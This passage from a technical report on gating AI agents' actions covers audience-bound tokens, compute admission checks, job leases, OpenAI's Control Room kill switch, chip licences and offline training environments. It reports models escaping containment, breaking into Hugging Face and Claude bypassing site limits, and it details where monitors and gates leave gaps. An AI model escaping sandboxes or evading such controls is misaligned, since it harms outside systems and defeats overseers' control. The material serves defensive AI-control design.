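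DPoP also cannot protect against hostile code inside the requester, since that code can use the key just as the requester would. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, partly addresses this by keeping the key in the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, so the model never receives the key.

A DPoP proof does not cover the request body or the query string (the part of a web address after the question mark). Munoz's request hash covers the body but not the method or the address. A service that used both would still leave the query string unprotected, although it may contain the name of the system to change. Munoz suggests an additional signature over the whole request, but his reference implementation does not produce one.

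To get an audience-bound token, a requester must first tell the issuer which service it wants to use. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a way to do this in OAuth, a framework many web services use to grant access. *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) notes that the issuer does not have to confirm which service the token is for. A requester can ask for a narrow token and unknowingly receive a broader one, so the check at the receiving end is the one to rely on.

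The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools, combines several of these standards. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the agent's software to name the tool server in every token request, even if the issuer does not support this, and requires the server to reject tokens issued for any other service. According to WorkOS (2026), this July 2026 revision was still current in September, and naming the server has been required since June 2025. The revision also requires the agent's software to check the issuer's identity when a response includes it. The Agentic AI Foundation expects such changes to reduce the chance that a service wrongly accepts credentials from another setting.

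Authorization as a whole is optional in MCP, and the rules apply only to tool servers that the agent reaches over the web. Even an MCP token that meets every requirement is broader than a permit, because it grants a scope, such as writing files, and not permission for one particular write. Silverlock notes that the protocol sets no policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the harness or the tool server has to enforce one.

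### Confused deputies

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for someone who should not have it. Suppose the company's release service holds the password for production and replaces models on request. The refund agent has a token for searching the company's documentation, and it sends this token to the release service along with a new model. If the service checks only that the company's issuer signed the token, it will accept the token and use its own password to put the model into production. With an audience check, the service would reject the token because it names the documentation service.

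The same confusion can arise when a service forwards a token it has received. If the release service passed the agent's token to the store where the company keeps its models, the store would have to accept a token addressed to a different service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids tool servers from forwarding tokens this way and requires them to use a separate token when they call another service.

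Token exchange, another OAuth standard, is one way to get that token. As Silverlock explains, a service can exchange a token for one that covers a narrower audience, resource or scope. The new token can also name the program now acting and any that acted before it. The model store could then use the token to identify that the release service was acting for the refund agent, and refuse the request if the agent should not have access.

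Audience binding does not prevent every misuse of a token. The agent might obtain a genuine token for the release service so that it can update a test model, then name the production model in its request. The token's audience is correct, so the service also has to compare the request with what the agent is allowed to do, and an action digest makes that comparison exact.

### Changes between the check and the effect

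A permit can match its request and still be out of date. Suppose the decision point approves the fine-tuning job at 10:00:00 and the gate starts it at 10:00:20. In those 20 seconds, someone may have changed the training data or used up the cluster's budget. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Sometimes the request itself changes between authorization and execution. In Silverlock's design, the software that will carry out an action first freezes the complete request, including its arguments and recipient. The decision point authorizes the frozen version, which the software then executes.

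Munoz also pairs each permit with a closing record that includes a hash of the request as sent, so that an auditor can compare it with the hash in the permit. In his reference implementation, however, the hash in the closing record is copied from the permit, so the two match whatever the system sent. The protection comes instead from comparing the requests before sending, which the implementation does on the paths it manages.

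An action digest also cannot detect changes to things the request points to. If the job asks for a file called "refund-examples", somebody can replace that file after approval, and the request will still match its digest. A safer request includes a hash of the file's contents, which the gate can check against the file.

Other conditions lie outside the request. The UT Austin slides describe a program that publishes a make-up quiz for one student. The approver can see the recipient, a hash of the questions, and confirmation that the student has made no attempts and the quiz is not yet public. Just before publishing, the program checks these facts again. If any of them has changed, it stops and prepares a new request for approval. For the new support model, the condition might be that production is still running version 17. If an engineer has since deployed version 18 to fix an urgent fault,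 the agent's deployment would undo the repair.

Checking later shortens the gap between the check and the effect but does not close it. Closing it requires combining the two in one operation, such as "replace the model only if the current version is 17", which many databases support. Email has no such operation, so a gate can only check as late as possible before sending.

Queues make this harder because a busy cluster may hold the fine-tuning job for two hours before starting it. If the gate checks the permit only when the job joins the queue, the approval is two hours old when the job starts. A 300-second permit will have expired by then, so a gate that checks only at the start would reject the job. The company could check at both moments and require a fresh permit for the second check.

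### Permissions that shrink during a task

An agent's own actions can also make a harmless permission dangerous. An open internet connection, for example, may be safe until the agent reads customer records. Silverlock's Agent Access Model therefore judges every action against the task and everything the task has already touched. When a task begins, the system sets its maximum permissions to the overlap between an approved template for that kind of task, the authority of the person who started it, the authority of the agent's service, and the resource owners' policies. These permissions can only shrink during the task.

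Silverlock calls the shrinking mechanism the Trust Ratchet. Operators declare in advance which events trigger it and which permissions each event removes. His example is an agent that compares a payment company's settlement report with two internal ledgers every night. Once the agent reads the protected data, it loses its connections to the payment company and to vendor support, but it can still post its summary to the finance team.

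The harness withholds the protected data from the agent until every enforcement point has confirmed that it has switched to the new restrictions. Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file is difficult to enforce when the job and the egress gate are on different machines. Waiting for confirmation solves this because the gate is already blocking outbound traffic when the agent receives the data. The gate also has to discard earlier decisions, because otherwise an unexpired permit from before the read would allow traffic out again.

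The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture, which is less precise than a specification that two companies could implement separately and expect their systems to work together. Silverlock accepts that coarse rules will block harmless actions along with harmful ones. Silverlock also accepts that the ratchet does not prove a permitted output is safe, so the finance summary could still contain an account number.

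### The 2026 drafts and patents

The proposals written for AI permits have much less standing than the token standards. The JSON Web Token and DPoP standards went through public review and represent IETF community consensus. Lee, Munoz and Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, have published individual Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that the IETF has not adopted. Such drafts are valid for at most six months and carry a notice to cite them only as "work in progress". Lee's expires on 6 December 2026, Munoz's two on 19 January 2027 and Das's on 13 March 2027.

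Lee defines the gate's rule most exactly. In slightly simplified form, the gate commits an effect *e* only if

Verify(*e*, *r*, *P*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *ctx*) = ALLOW

where *r* is the permit, *P*ₜ and *R*ₜ are the state of the policy and of revocations at time *t*, and *ctx* is any other explicit context. The subscripts matter because the gate has to use the policy in force when the effect is about to happen, which may differ from the one under which the issuer signed. Lee acknowledges that the rule does not ensure that the policy is right, that the root of trust is sound or that every route passes through a gate. For high-risk effects he recommends a second check, in which the gate issues a further token and the receiving system verifies it.

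Das requires two checks. A protected environment first validates the action and releases authority for it. An independent "finality sink" then verifies this authority immediately before the effect. The authority is valid only for one action at one sink, and a copy of it is useless by itself. The effect must be impossible to complete without the sink's approval. Das has also published reference code and measurements of the delay it adds.

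Munoz uses the word "permit" differently, to mean a signed record of a decision, including a refusal. These records remain as evidence long after any short-lived token has expired. Like a log, they help an auditor but do not block any action by themselves. Munoz acknowledges that his reference implementation does not yet sign permits in the format his draft requires and does not fully meet the requirement for closing records.

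In April 2026 the United States Patent and Trademark Office granted Lee a patent on NOVACOV, a design in which an agent needs a short-lived permit before it can use a device or send anything over a network. The permit can be a lease. If the agent misses a renewal, the gate puts it on hold, then denies the action if the agent still does not renew within a set period. The ORPRG patent describes much the same mechanism as Lee's draft, which also uses the name ORPRG, so the draft and the two patents are not three independent arguments for the approach. Patent examiners do not build the system or try to break into it, so neither patent is evidence that its design works.

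The NOVACOV patent also gives "audience" an unusual meaning. In JSON Web Tokens and MCP, the audience is the service that should accept the token. NOVACOV calls a permit audience-bound if it is tied to an agent, a mission or a tenant (a customer with its own space on a shared system). In the worked permit, the requester field provides this binding. A different agent couldn't use a permit bound only in NOVACOV's sense, but the refund agent could still take it to cluster B, where the agent and the job would both match the permit. Lee's draft has an optional audience field that identifies a downstream verifier, which is much closer to ordinary web usage. A company that buys an "audience-bound" product should find out whether the gate checks who is using the permit, where they are using it, or both.

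## Observed practice: gates on compute jobs

The permit in the worked example expires after five minutes, but the fine-tuning job it allows may run for hours, and developers may train their most capable models for months. A gate on compute jobs therefore has to control both whether a job may start and whether it may continue. Cluster software has long supported checks when a job starts. Checks on running jobs are newer, and much of the public detail about them comes from OpenAI, which changed its practice several times between August and November 2026.

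### From submission to running accelerators

Suppose the company's cluster runs on Kubernetes. The agent sends its request to the API server, the component that receives ordinary requests to change what the cluster is running. The request then goes through six steps, the last of which repeats while the job runs:

1. **Identity.** The API server establishes which agent is asking and whether its role allows it to create jobs at all.
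2. **Quota.** The cluster compares the request with what the agent's team has left. If the team may use 100 accelerators (processors built for training and running models) and its other jobs hold 50, a request for 64 fails.
3. **Admission check.** The gate verifies the permit and compares it with the job.
4. **Scheduling.** The scheduler looks for machines with 64 free accelerators, which may take hours.
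5. **Credentials.** As the job starts, it receives the credentials it needs to read the training data and the old model.
6. **Renewal.** The job's permission lapses unless a service outside the job extends it.

Kubernetes has standard features for the first five steps, although the company has to supply the permit check itself. Kubernetes has no standard feature for renewing a job's permission.

Admission control takes place after the API server identifies the requester and before it stores the request. The scheduler works only from stored requests, so a rejected request does not run. In the first of two rounds, components may change the request, for example by filling in default settings or adding a helper program that collects logs. In the second, they may only accept or reject it, and a single rejection blocks it. The company can write simple rules into the server itself or have the server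 send each request to a separate service and wait for a response. An administrator chooses what happens if no response comes.

A permit gate would run as a separate service in the second round, because in the first round another component could alter the job after the gate had approved it. By the second round, however, the cluster has added its own settings, so the job no longer matches what the agent submitted. The decision point therefore has to include those additions when it calculates the action digest, or the canonical form has to leave out any additions that cannot change what the job does.

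A gate that examines only jobs would also miss programs started in other ways. In Kubernetes, a job is a record from which the cluster creates pods, the units that run, and an agent with the right role can create a pod without a job. The gate therefore has to examine pods too, and recognise those that belong to a job it has already admitted. Someone who can log in to a machine in the cluster may be able to start a program there without going through the API server. Such a gate also cannot protect its own settings. The API server does not send changes to those settings to the outside services, so that a faulty service cannot lock out the administrators who need to repair it. The company has to make sure that no agent has a role that can edit those settings.

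### What the permit should name

The action digest already ties the permit to one exact request. The request itself should state everything that affects what the job can do, and some component has to hold the job to each item once it is running. For the refund task, the list might look like this:

| Item | Value in the example | What holds the running job to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 17 of the support model, identified by a hash of its weights | The model store, which releases only that version |
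| Code | A hash of the packaged program and of the library it will download | The machine, which refuses a package with a different hash |
| Data | A hash of the approved file of refund examples | The data store, which releases only that file |
| Tools | The package installer | The service that runs the tools |
| Network class | Web proxy only | The cluster's network rules |
| Compute budget | 384 accelerator-hours | A meter outside the job |
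| End time | 18:00 | The cluster, which can end a job at a deadline |

The budget allows 64 accelerators to run for six hours. The end time is still needed, because the same job on 8 accelerators could run for two days within that budget. The library's hash limits the agent to one version. Under the original plan, the agent would have downloaded whatever version the public repository offered.

### Why a long run needs a lease

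An admission check cannot reflect anything that happens after it. During a long run, an engineer may suspend the agent, the company may tighten its rules, or the model may become more capable than anyone expected.

With a lease, the job's permission might last ten minutes at a time. Before each renewal, the decision point would check that the agent is still in good standing, that budget remains and that the current rules still allow the job. If an engineer withdrew permission just after a renewal, the job would run for at most ten more minutes and use about 11 accelerator-hours, whereas with only a check at the start it could use all 384.

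Something outside the job has to enforce the lease. Expiring credentials do this only partly, because a job that has already copied its training data into memory no longer needs the credential for the data store. The company also needs a way to stop the processes themselves. Stopping them abruptly loses work, but at most 32 accelerator-hours if the job saves its progress every half hour.

### OpenAI's clusters in 2024

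OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that used several of these parts and ran on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Roles limited what each workload could do, and admission policies set a security baseline for workloads' privileges and network access. Some higher-risk tasks ran with additional isolation.

OpenAI's AccessManager service handled people's access. Several people had to approve a request to reach storage that held unreleased model weights, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless somebody renewed them. These grants were leases on a researcher's access, not on a running job. The admission policies, as OpenAI described them, concerned how a workload was set up, so a job that met the baseline could pass regardless of what it was meant to train. The company was mainly worried about theft of its weights, and it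 allowed exceptions to the controls where research required them.

### Workload classes and the 30-minute rule

By August 2026 OpenAI was also guarding against its own models. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after testing a model in development called Astra, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. A gate that checked jobs only at the start would not have stopped work already running.

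OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out requirements for different classes of workload:

| Workload | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Runs code that a model wrote, or other untrusted code | Stronger isolation from the rest of the system |
| Higher-risk or untrusted | Network isolation that one compromised component cannot defeat by itself |
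| Involves Astra, cyber models or other cyber work | The strictest security safeguards |
| Reinforcement learning or evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring |
| Any use of Astra with tools | Monitoring |

After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By its account, people then reviewed and cleared workloads one at a time. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved work to environments that met the new standard, prioritising safety and alignment work. If each job's permit named its model, tools and network class, an admission check could apply most of this table automatically.

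The monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model to produce output) it covers, though the amount varies a good deal between workloads. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring covered all frontier RL runs and evaluations, and internal use of the coding agent Codex, by the end of October.

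When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule resembles failing closed in that doubt leads to a pause, but the activity continues during those 30 minutes, and for longer if staff do not act. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects a concern, so an activity could continue for an hour even if both time limits are met.

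According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor flagged a training run in September within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. There was confusion about whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

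### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training itself. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

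The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures in the proposed guidelines. Developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They would keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite, and build an alert system that pages someone and pauses the run automatically. The guidelines cover only RL training, not later use of the model.

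People decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large frontier RL run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

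By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. Six weeks earlier the company had described full safety cases as an aspiration, so many of these documents are probably much less thorough than the ones aviation regulators expect.

### Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that can stop a job without the cooperation of the job's own code. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central service that tracks research inference and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the sequence:

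1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique job ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

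Diario TI notes that the refusal applies to every engine and model the job uses. If Control Room is unavailable, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this fail-closed mode was already in force for frontier research in November and would reach other research within days.

Unlike the signed permit in the worked example, the job ID here points to a central record, so OpenAI can withdraw a job's permission by changing that record. The disadvantage is that the engines constantly depend on Control Room. To handle the number of requests, the system caches recent answers, so a stopped job may receive output for another 35 seconds. A cached answer therefore works like a very short lease. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

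OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write and run their own job code, which changes often and differs from team to team. All research inference goes through a small number of engine programs, which the jobs do not control. Some gaps remain:

- The job's other processes may keep running after Control Room has cut off its model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. If the model has already started a harmful script, the script may carry on.
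- Some training does not use an inference engine. The refund job adjusts the model to fit written examples, and it might never ask an engine for output.
- Someone with accelerators and a copy of the weights could run a model on an engine that lacks the check. The Insider reports that OpenAI searches continuously for models running outside the system.
- The engine checks whether a job still has permission. No step in Raj's sequence compares the job's code or data with what its safety case covers.

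Control Room also shortens only the last part of a response. The 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. In September, detection took 15 minutes and the decision took hours.

All of this comes from OpenAI or from journalists reporting its statements, which are good evidence of how the company intends its system to work but not of its coverage. To measure coverage, an outsider would need to know what share of all research inference passed through the check in a given week and how many models the searches found running outside the check. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

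### Automatic gates and human decisions

The controls at OpenAI differ in who makes the decision, and in what happens if nobody makes one.

| Control | Who or what decides | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for Astra workloads | People | The workload stays on hold |
| Critical monitoring alert | Software raises it, and people decide whether to pause | The activity continues |
| Safety review before a new stage | People | The model does not advance |
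| Stopping a job through Control Room | A person or a monitoring system requests the stop, and software enforces it | The job continues |
| Control Room outage | Software | Inference stops |

Control Room fails closed when it breaks down, but while it is working, a registered job continues until someone objects. Under a lease, a job would stop unless the lease was renewed, so harmless jobs would also stop whenever the people or software responsible for renewals fell behind.

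Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made commitments about how people make decisions about a model, but these do not specify how a cluster would refuse a particular job. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind submits a response plan to internal safety councils or similar bodies for approval. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down as OpenAI had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

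### Licences built into the chip

An administrator with enough access, or an agent that obtains the same access, can switch off any of the gates described so far. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants kill switches built into the hardware, because software safeguards are designed on the assumption that the hardware underneath is secure. His remarks are a proposal rather than a description of an existing product.

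A hardware licence is a permit that the accelerator itself checks. The chip works only while it has an unexpired licence, signed by an issuer whose public key the manufacturer built in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some circuitry that the chip needs. It verifies licences and keeps a usage allowance, which falls with every authorised computation. With this allowance, the chip does not need a clock that its owner cannot set back. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

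*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the check in a separate processor. In this design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside go through this processor, so it can enforce rules about the work. It could require an unexpired licence for any computation above a certain size, or the approval of several governments for a large new training run. It could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The update requirement would act as a lease on the chip, but a three-month lease is far too long to help with an agent that goes wrong within hours.

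Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Ansari rates hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible but without a working prototype) and speculative. The ratings for monitoring are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
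|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity | Currently deployable if customers cooperate; near-term if they try to evade it |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
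| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |

Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. By one estimate in the taxonomy, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. If the firms had started in April 2026, when Ansari published, the mechanism would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

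A chip's owner can spend years trying to tamper with it in private. In the FlexHEG design, a tampered enclosure erases the chip's secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals international nuclear inspectors rely on, and considers absolute protection the wrong standard. That may suit a treaty, but a seal only helps if someone inspects it, and the chip may have done the forbidden work by then. For a company guarding against its own agents, physical tampering matters less than remote access. Existing chips have counters that a licence system could use, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can reach them.

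Whoever holds the signing key can shut down other people's computers by refusing to renew their licences, and a thief with the key could license anything. Petrie and colleagues do not assign this power to a particular body. Their design could let the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between control the rules. They want the whole design open to inspection and suggest that some workloads could be irrevocably allowed. Requiring several signatures would make theft and abuse harder, but if the signatories could not agree, chips would stop working as their licences expired.

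Chips without the mechanism are the hardest problem. Millions of accelerators already lack it, and a developer who wants to avoid licences could use those or buy from a manufacturer that leaves it out. Supporters can reply that older chips will matter less with time, because frontier training needs large numbers of recent chips, which few companies can make. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEGs could govern only frontier AI. Ansari warns that even this may not last, because chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated over roughly the time FlexHEGs would take to develop, and because more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites reduce the need for large clusters of the newest chips. A single company has an easier task, since it can refuse to release the weights of its most capable models to unlicensed chips.

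## Observed practice: gates on outbound traffic

The permit for the fine-tuning job sets its network class to "web proxy only". The scheduler can read that entry but cannot enforce it, because the job makes its connections after it has started. The job will also run code from a downloaded package that nobody at the company wrote. The network itself therefore has to enforce the restriction, whatever connections the job attempts. Companies have long used the necessary components to protect against intruders and carelessly written software. In 2026, after models had reached outside systems without permission, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and cut some of their own work on AI models off from the live internet.

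### One package download, layer by layer

Suppose the job needs version 2.4 of a package that cleans up text. It cannot fetch the package directly because the cluster's machines have no default route, which is the route a machine uses for any address not listed in its routing table. The job's machine can directly reach only the data store, the model store and the proxy. This restriction works without any component having to detect suspicious connections. The company should still block direct outbound traffic at the edge of the network, since code that took control of the machine could add a route.

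The package installer refers to the repository by name, and computers normally use a name server to turn a name into a numerical address. An ordinary name server forwards any query it cannot resolve to other servers on the internet, so it is itself a connection to the outside. The cluster's name server resolves only the names of machines inside the network and forwards nothing. The installer gets the proxy's address from it, and the proxy looks up the repository. Mistakes in the name service matter as much as mistakes in the proxy. OpenAI paused frontier training in September 2026 after a model got out through a misconfigured name service.

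The proxy is the gate itself. Ordinary installers do not support permits, so a small helper program obtains one and attaches it to the request. The helper does this after the job starts so that the permit does not expire in the queue. The permit names the egress gate as its audience, and its action digest covers the repository's name, the full path to version 2.4 and an empty request body. The proxy confirms that the repository is on its list of destinations, then checks the permit as the compute gate did. If the repository redirects the request to another server, the proxy treats the redirect as a new request, which needs its own permit.

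The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the comparison. If the job's encrypted connection ran straight to the repository, the proxy could read the repository's name but not the path or the body, so it could not calculate the digest. The job's connection therefore has to end at the proxy, which opens a second encrypted connection to the repository. This makes the proxy a sensitive machine, because everything the cluster sends out is readable there. Some programs do not work through such a proxy, and the company has to replace them or do without.

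The public repository requires no password. If the company used a paid repository instead, the proxy would hold the access key and add it to each request after the checks. Malicious code in a package could then send requests that the permit allows through the proxy, but it could not copy the key to use elsewhere. The proxy also removes the permit before forwarding the request, because the repository does not need it.

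Finally, the proxy counts how much data the job sends. Asking for a package takes a few kilobytes, even if the package is 40 megabytes. A limit of 100 kilobytes of outbound data for the whole job would not hinder the download, but would keep most of a large file of customer conversations from leaving through the proxy.

### Lists, permits and no internet at all

The download passed through both a list of destinations and a permit check. A company could instead use the list alone or remove the outside connection. The table compares the three policies.

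| Policy | What it stops | What work it prevents | What trust remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed destinations | Traffic to every other destination | Tasks that need a site nobody has listed | Each listed service may receive anything the job can read |
| Permit for each request | Unapproved requests, even to listed services | Open-ended browsing, where nobody knows in advance which pages the agent will need | A service may misuse an approved request or return something harmful |
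| No live internet | Direct effects on outside systems, if the isolation holds | Tasks that need current information or a real transaction | The people and programs that prepare the offline material, and any support service that stays connected |

Lists are the oldest of the three at AI developers. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024) summarises a design that allowed outbound traffic only to predefined targets. A list is easy to check and understand, but it approves whole services. Many package repositories let anyone open an account and publish, so a site that the company listed as a source of code can also receive data. The proxy can narrow an entry to downloads from certain paths, and each such restriction makes the list more like a permit.

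Permits for single requests suit work that someone can describe in advance. If version 2.4 of a package depends on 30 other packages, the issuer can quickly sign all 31 permits. These permits are less suitable for research, because an agent comparing the wording of other companies' refund policies might open 200 pages, choosing each one based on what it read on the last. The decision point could approve every short request for a public page, but then the permits would add little to the list except a record of who requested what.

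Going offline removes the need to judge requests one by one, and it would be fairly easy for the refund job. A separate program, with internet access but no access to customer data, could fetch version 2.4 of the package the day before, scan it and store it inside the network. The job would then need no outside connection. The package might still be malicious, so the company would depend on the scan and on the hash in the job's permit. Any harm the package did would be limited to what the job can reach inside the network. An agent that books deliveries with a courier firm cannot work offline, because a saved copy of the courier's website cannot accept a booking.

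A company can use different policies for different jobs. It could keep jobs offline if they read customer data, require permits for jobs that make a few predictable requests, and use lists only for agents that handle nothing confidential.

### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes the strictest of these policies in large-scale use. The policy covers the environments where the company trains and evaluates frontier models, which may not have finished their safety training. It does not cover released models.

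OpenAI replaced the live web with what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents in training still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but none of these connects to the live internet. The agents can communicate only with other authorized agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". It accepts that a connection helps teach a model to browse, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), but the same connection gives a capable, misaligned agent a way to affect systems beyond the company's control.

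OpenAI lists several layers of isolation: sandboxes, which confine a single program; virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer for each workload; and the perimeters of the network and the cloud account. The company requires the boundary to hold against an agent that makes long and sophisticated efforts to cross it. Like Anderson's requirement for shared computers, this standard is stricter than one meant only to catch accidents.

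ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the model in the September incident found a way out of this same offline world. The company stopped frontier training, strengthened the containment and resumed on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents, running on its most capable cyber models, look for weaknesses using hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The agents found flaws in the layers that separate machines, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. This does not show that no route exists, and the result depends on the monitors as well as the barriers. OpenAI acknowledges that stronger models may discover unknown weaknesses. It has reserved computing power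 to keep testing, and its safety cases for training must now include such tests.

OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until its safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company did not say what those improvements would be. The default is cautious because access stays off until someone decides to restore it, but outsiders have no threshold for judging that decision.

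### The services that stay connected

TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication.

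Each of these exceptions accepts input from the workload and has a connection that the workload lacks, even though none exists to give a model access to the web. If the refund job crashes while reading a conversation, the error report may contain part of that conversation, and an outside supplier may receive it even if no one intends harm. OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of its remaining services that gave them limited internet access.

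OpenAI responded by patching software, tightening network restrictions and informing the suppliers. It had already removed some shared services in August because they might be vulnerable, and had reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a program holds even when it doesn't need them.

The refund company could put a gate on each exception in much the same way as on the package download:

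- **Metrics.** The relay accepts numbers under names that the company has fixed in advance, and no free text.
- **Logging.** Full logs stay in storage inside the network. Only an error code and a line number go to the supplier, and an engineer who wants to send more needs a permit.
- **Authentication.** The login service runs on its own machine, which can reach one outside address and has its own volume limit.

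The machines that run these services should have no default route either. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the logging service gets the open connection that the job was denied. With a second barrier behind each service, an attacker needs more than one flaw to get out. The restrictions do make faults harder to diagnose, because the supplier's engineers receive less information.

### Anthropic's limits on live access

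Anthropic published its own restrictions two weeks before OpenAI's post. A review of its models' activity had found cases in which Claude worked around site restrictions and submitted real forms on live websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Some of those evaluations could move offline. Anthropic discontinued others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

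The restriction lasts until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Like OpenAI's condition, this leaves the judgement to the company. Anthropic has also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour, and they blocked all the cases it had reported when it tested them. That is a reasonable first test, but Anthropic already knew those cases, so the result shows little about how the tools would handle a method that no model has used before.

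UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* adds that Anthropic plans to move the agents its staff use onto central infrastructure with strong isolation. OpenAI's strictest rules currently apply to frontier training and most evaluation, while Anthropic's strictest, its October measure, applies to internal evaluations.

When a rule requires an evaluation to run offline, someone also needs to confirm that it does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three earlier incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment, which let models reach the internet. An operator can guard against this with an admission check. Before the model starts, a test program in the same environment tries to contact an outside server that the operator runs. If the server answers, the evaluation does not begin. This catches a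 connection left open by mistake, but not a route that takes skill to find.

### Slowing the theft of model weights

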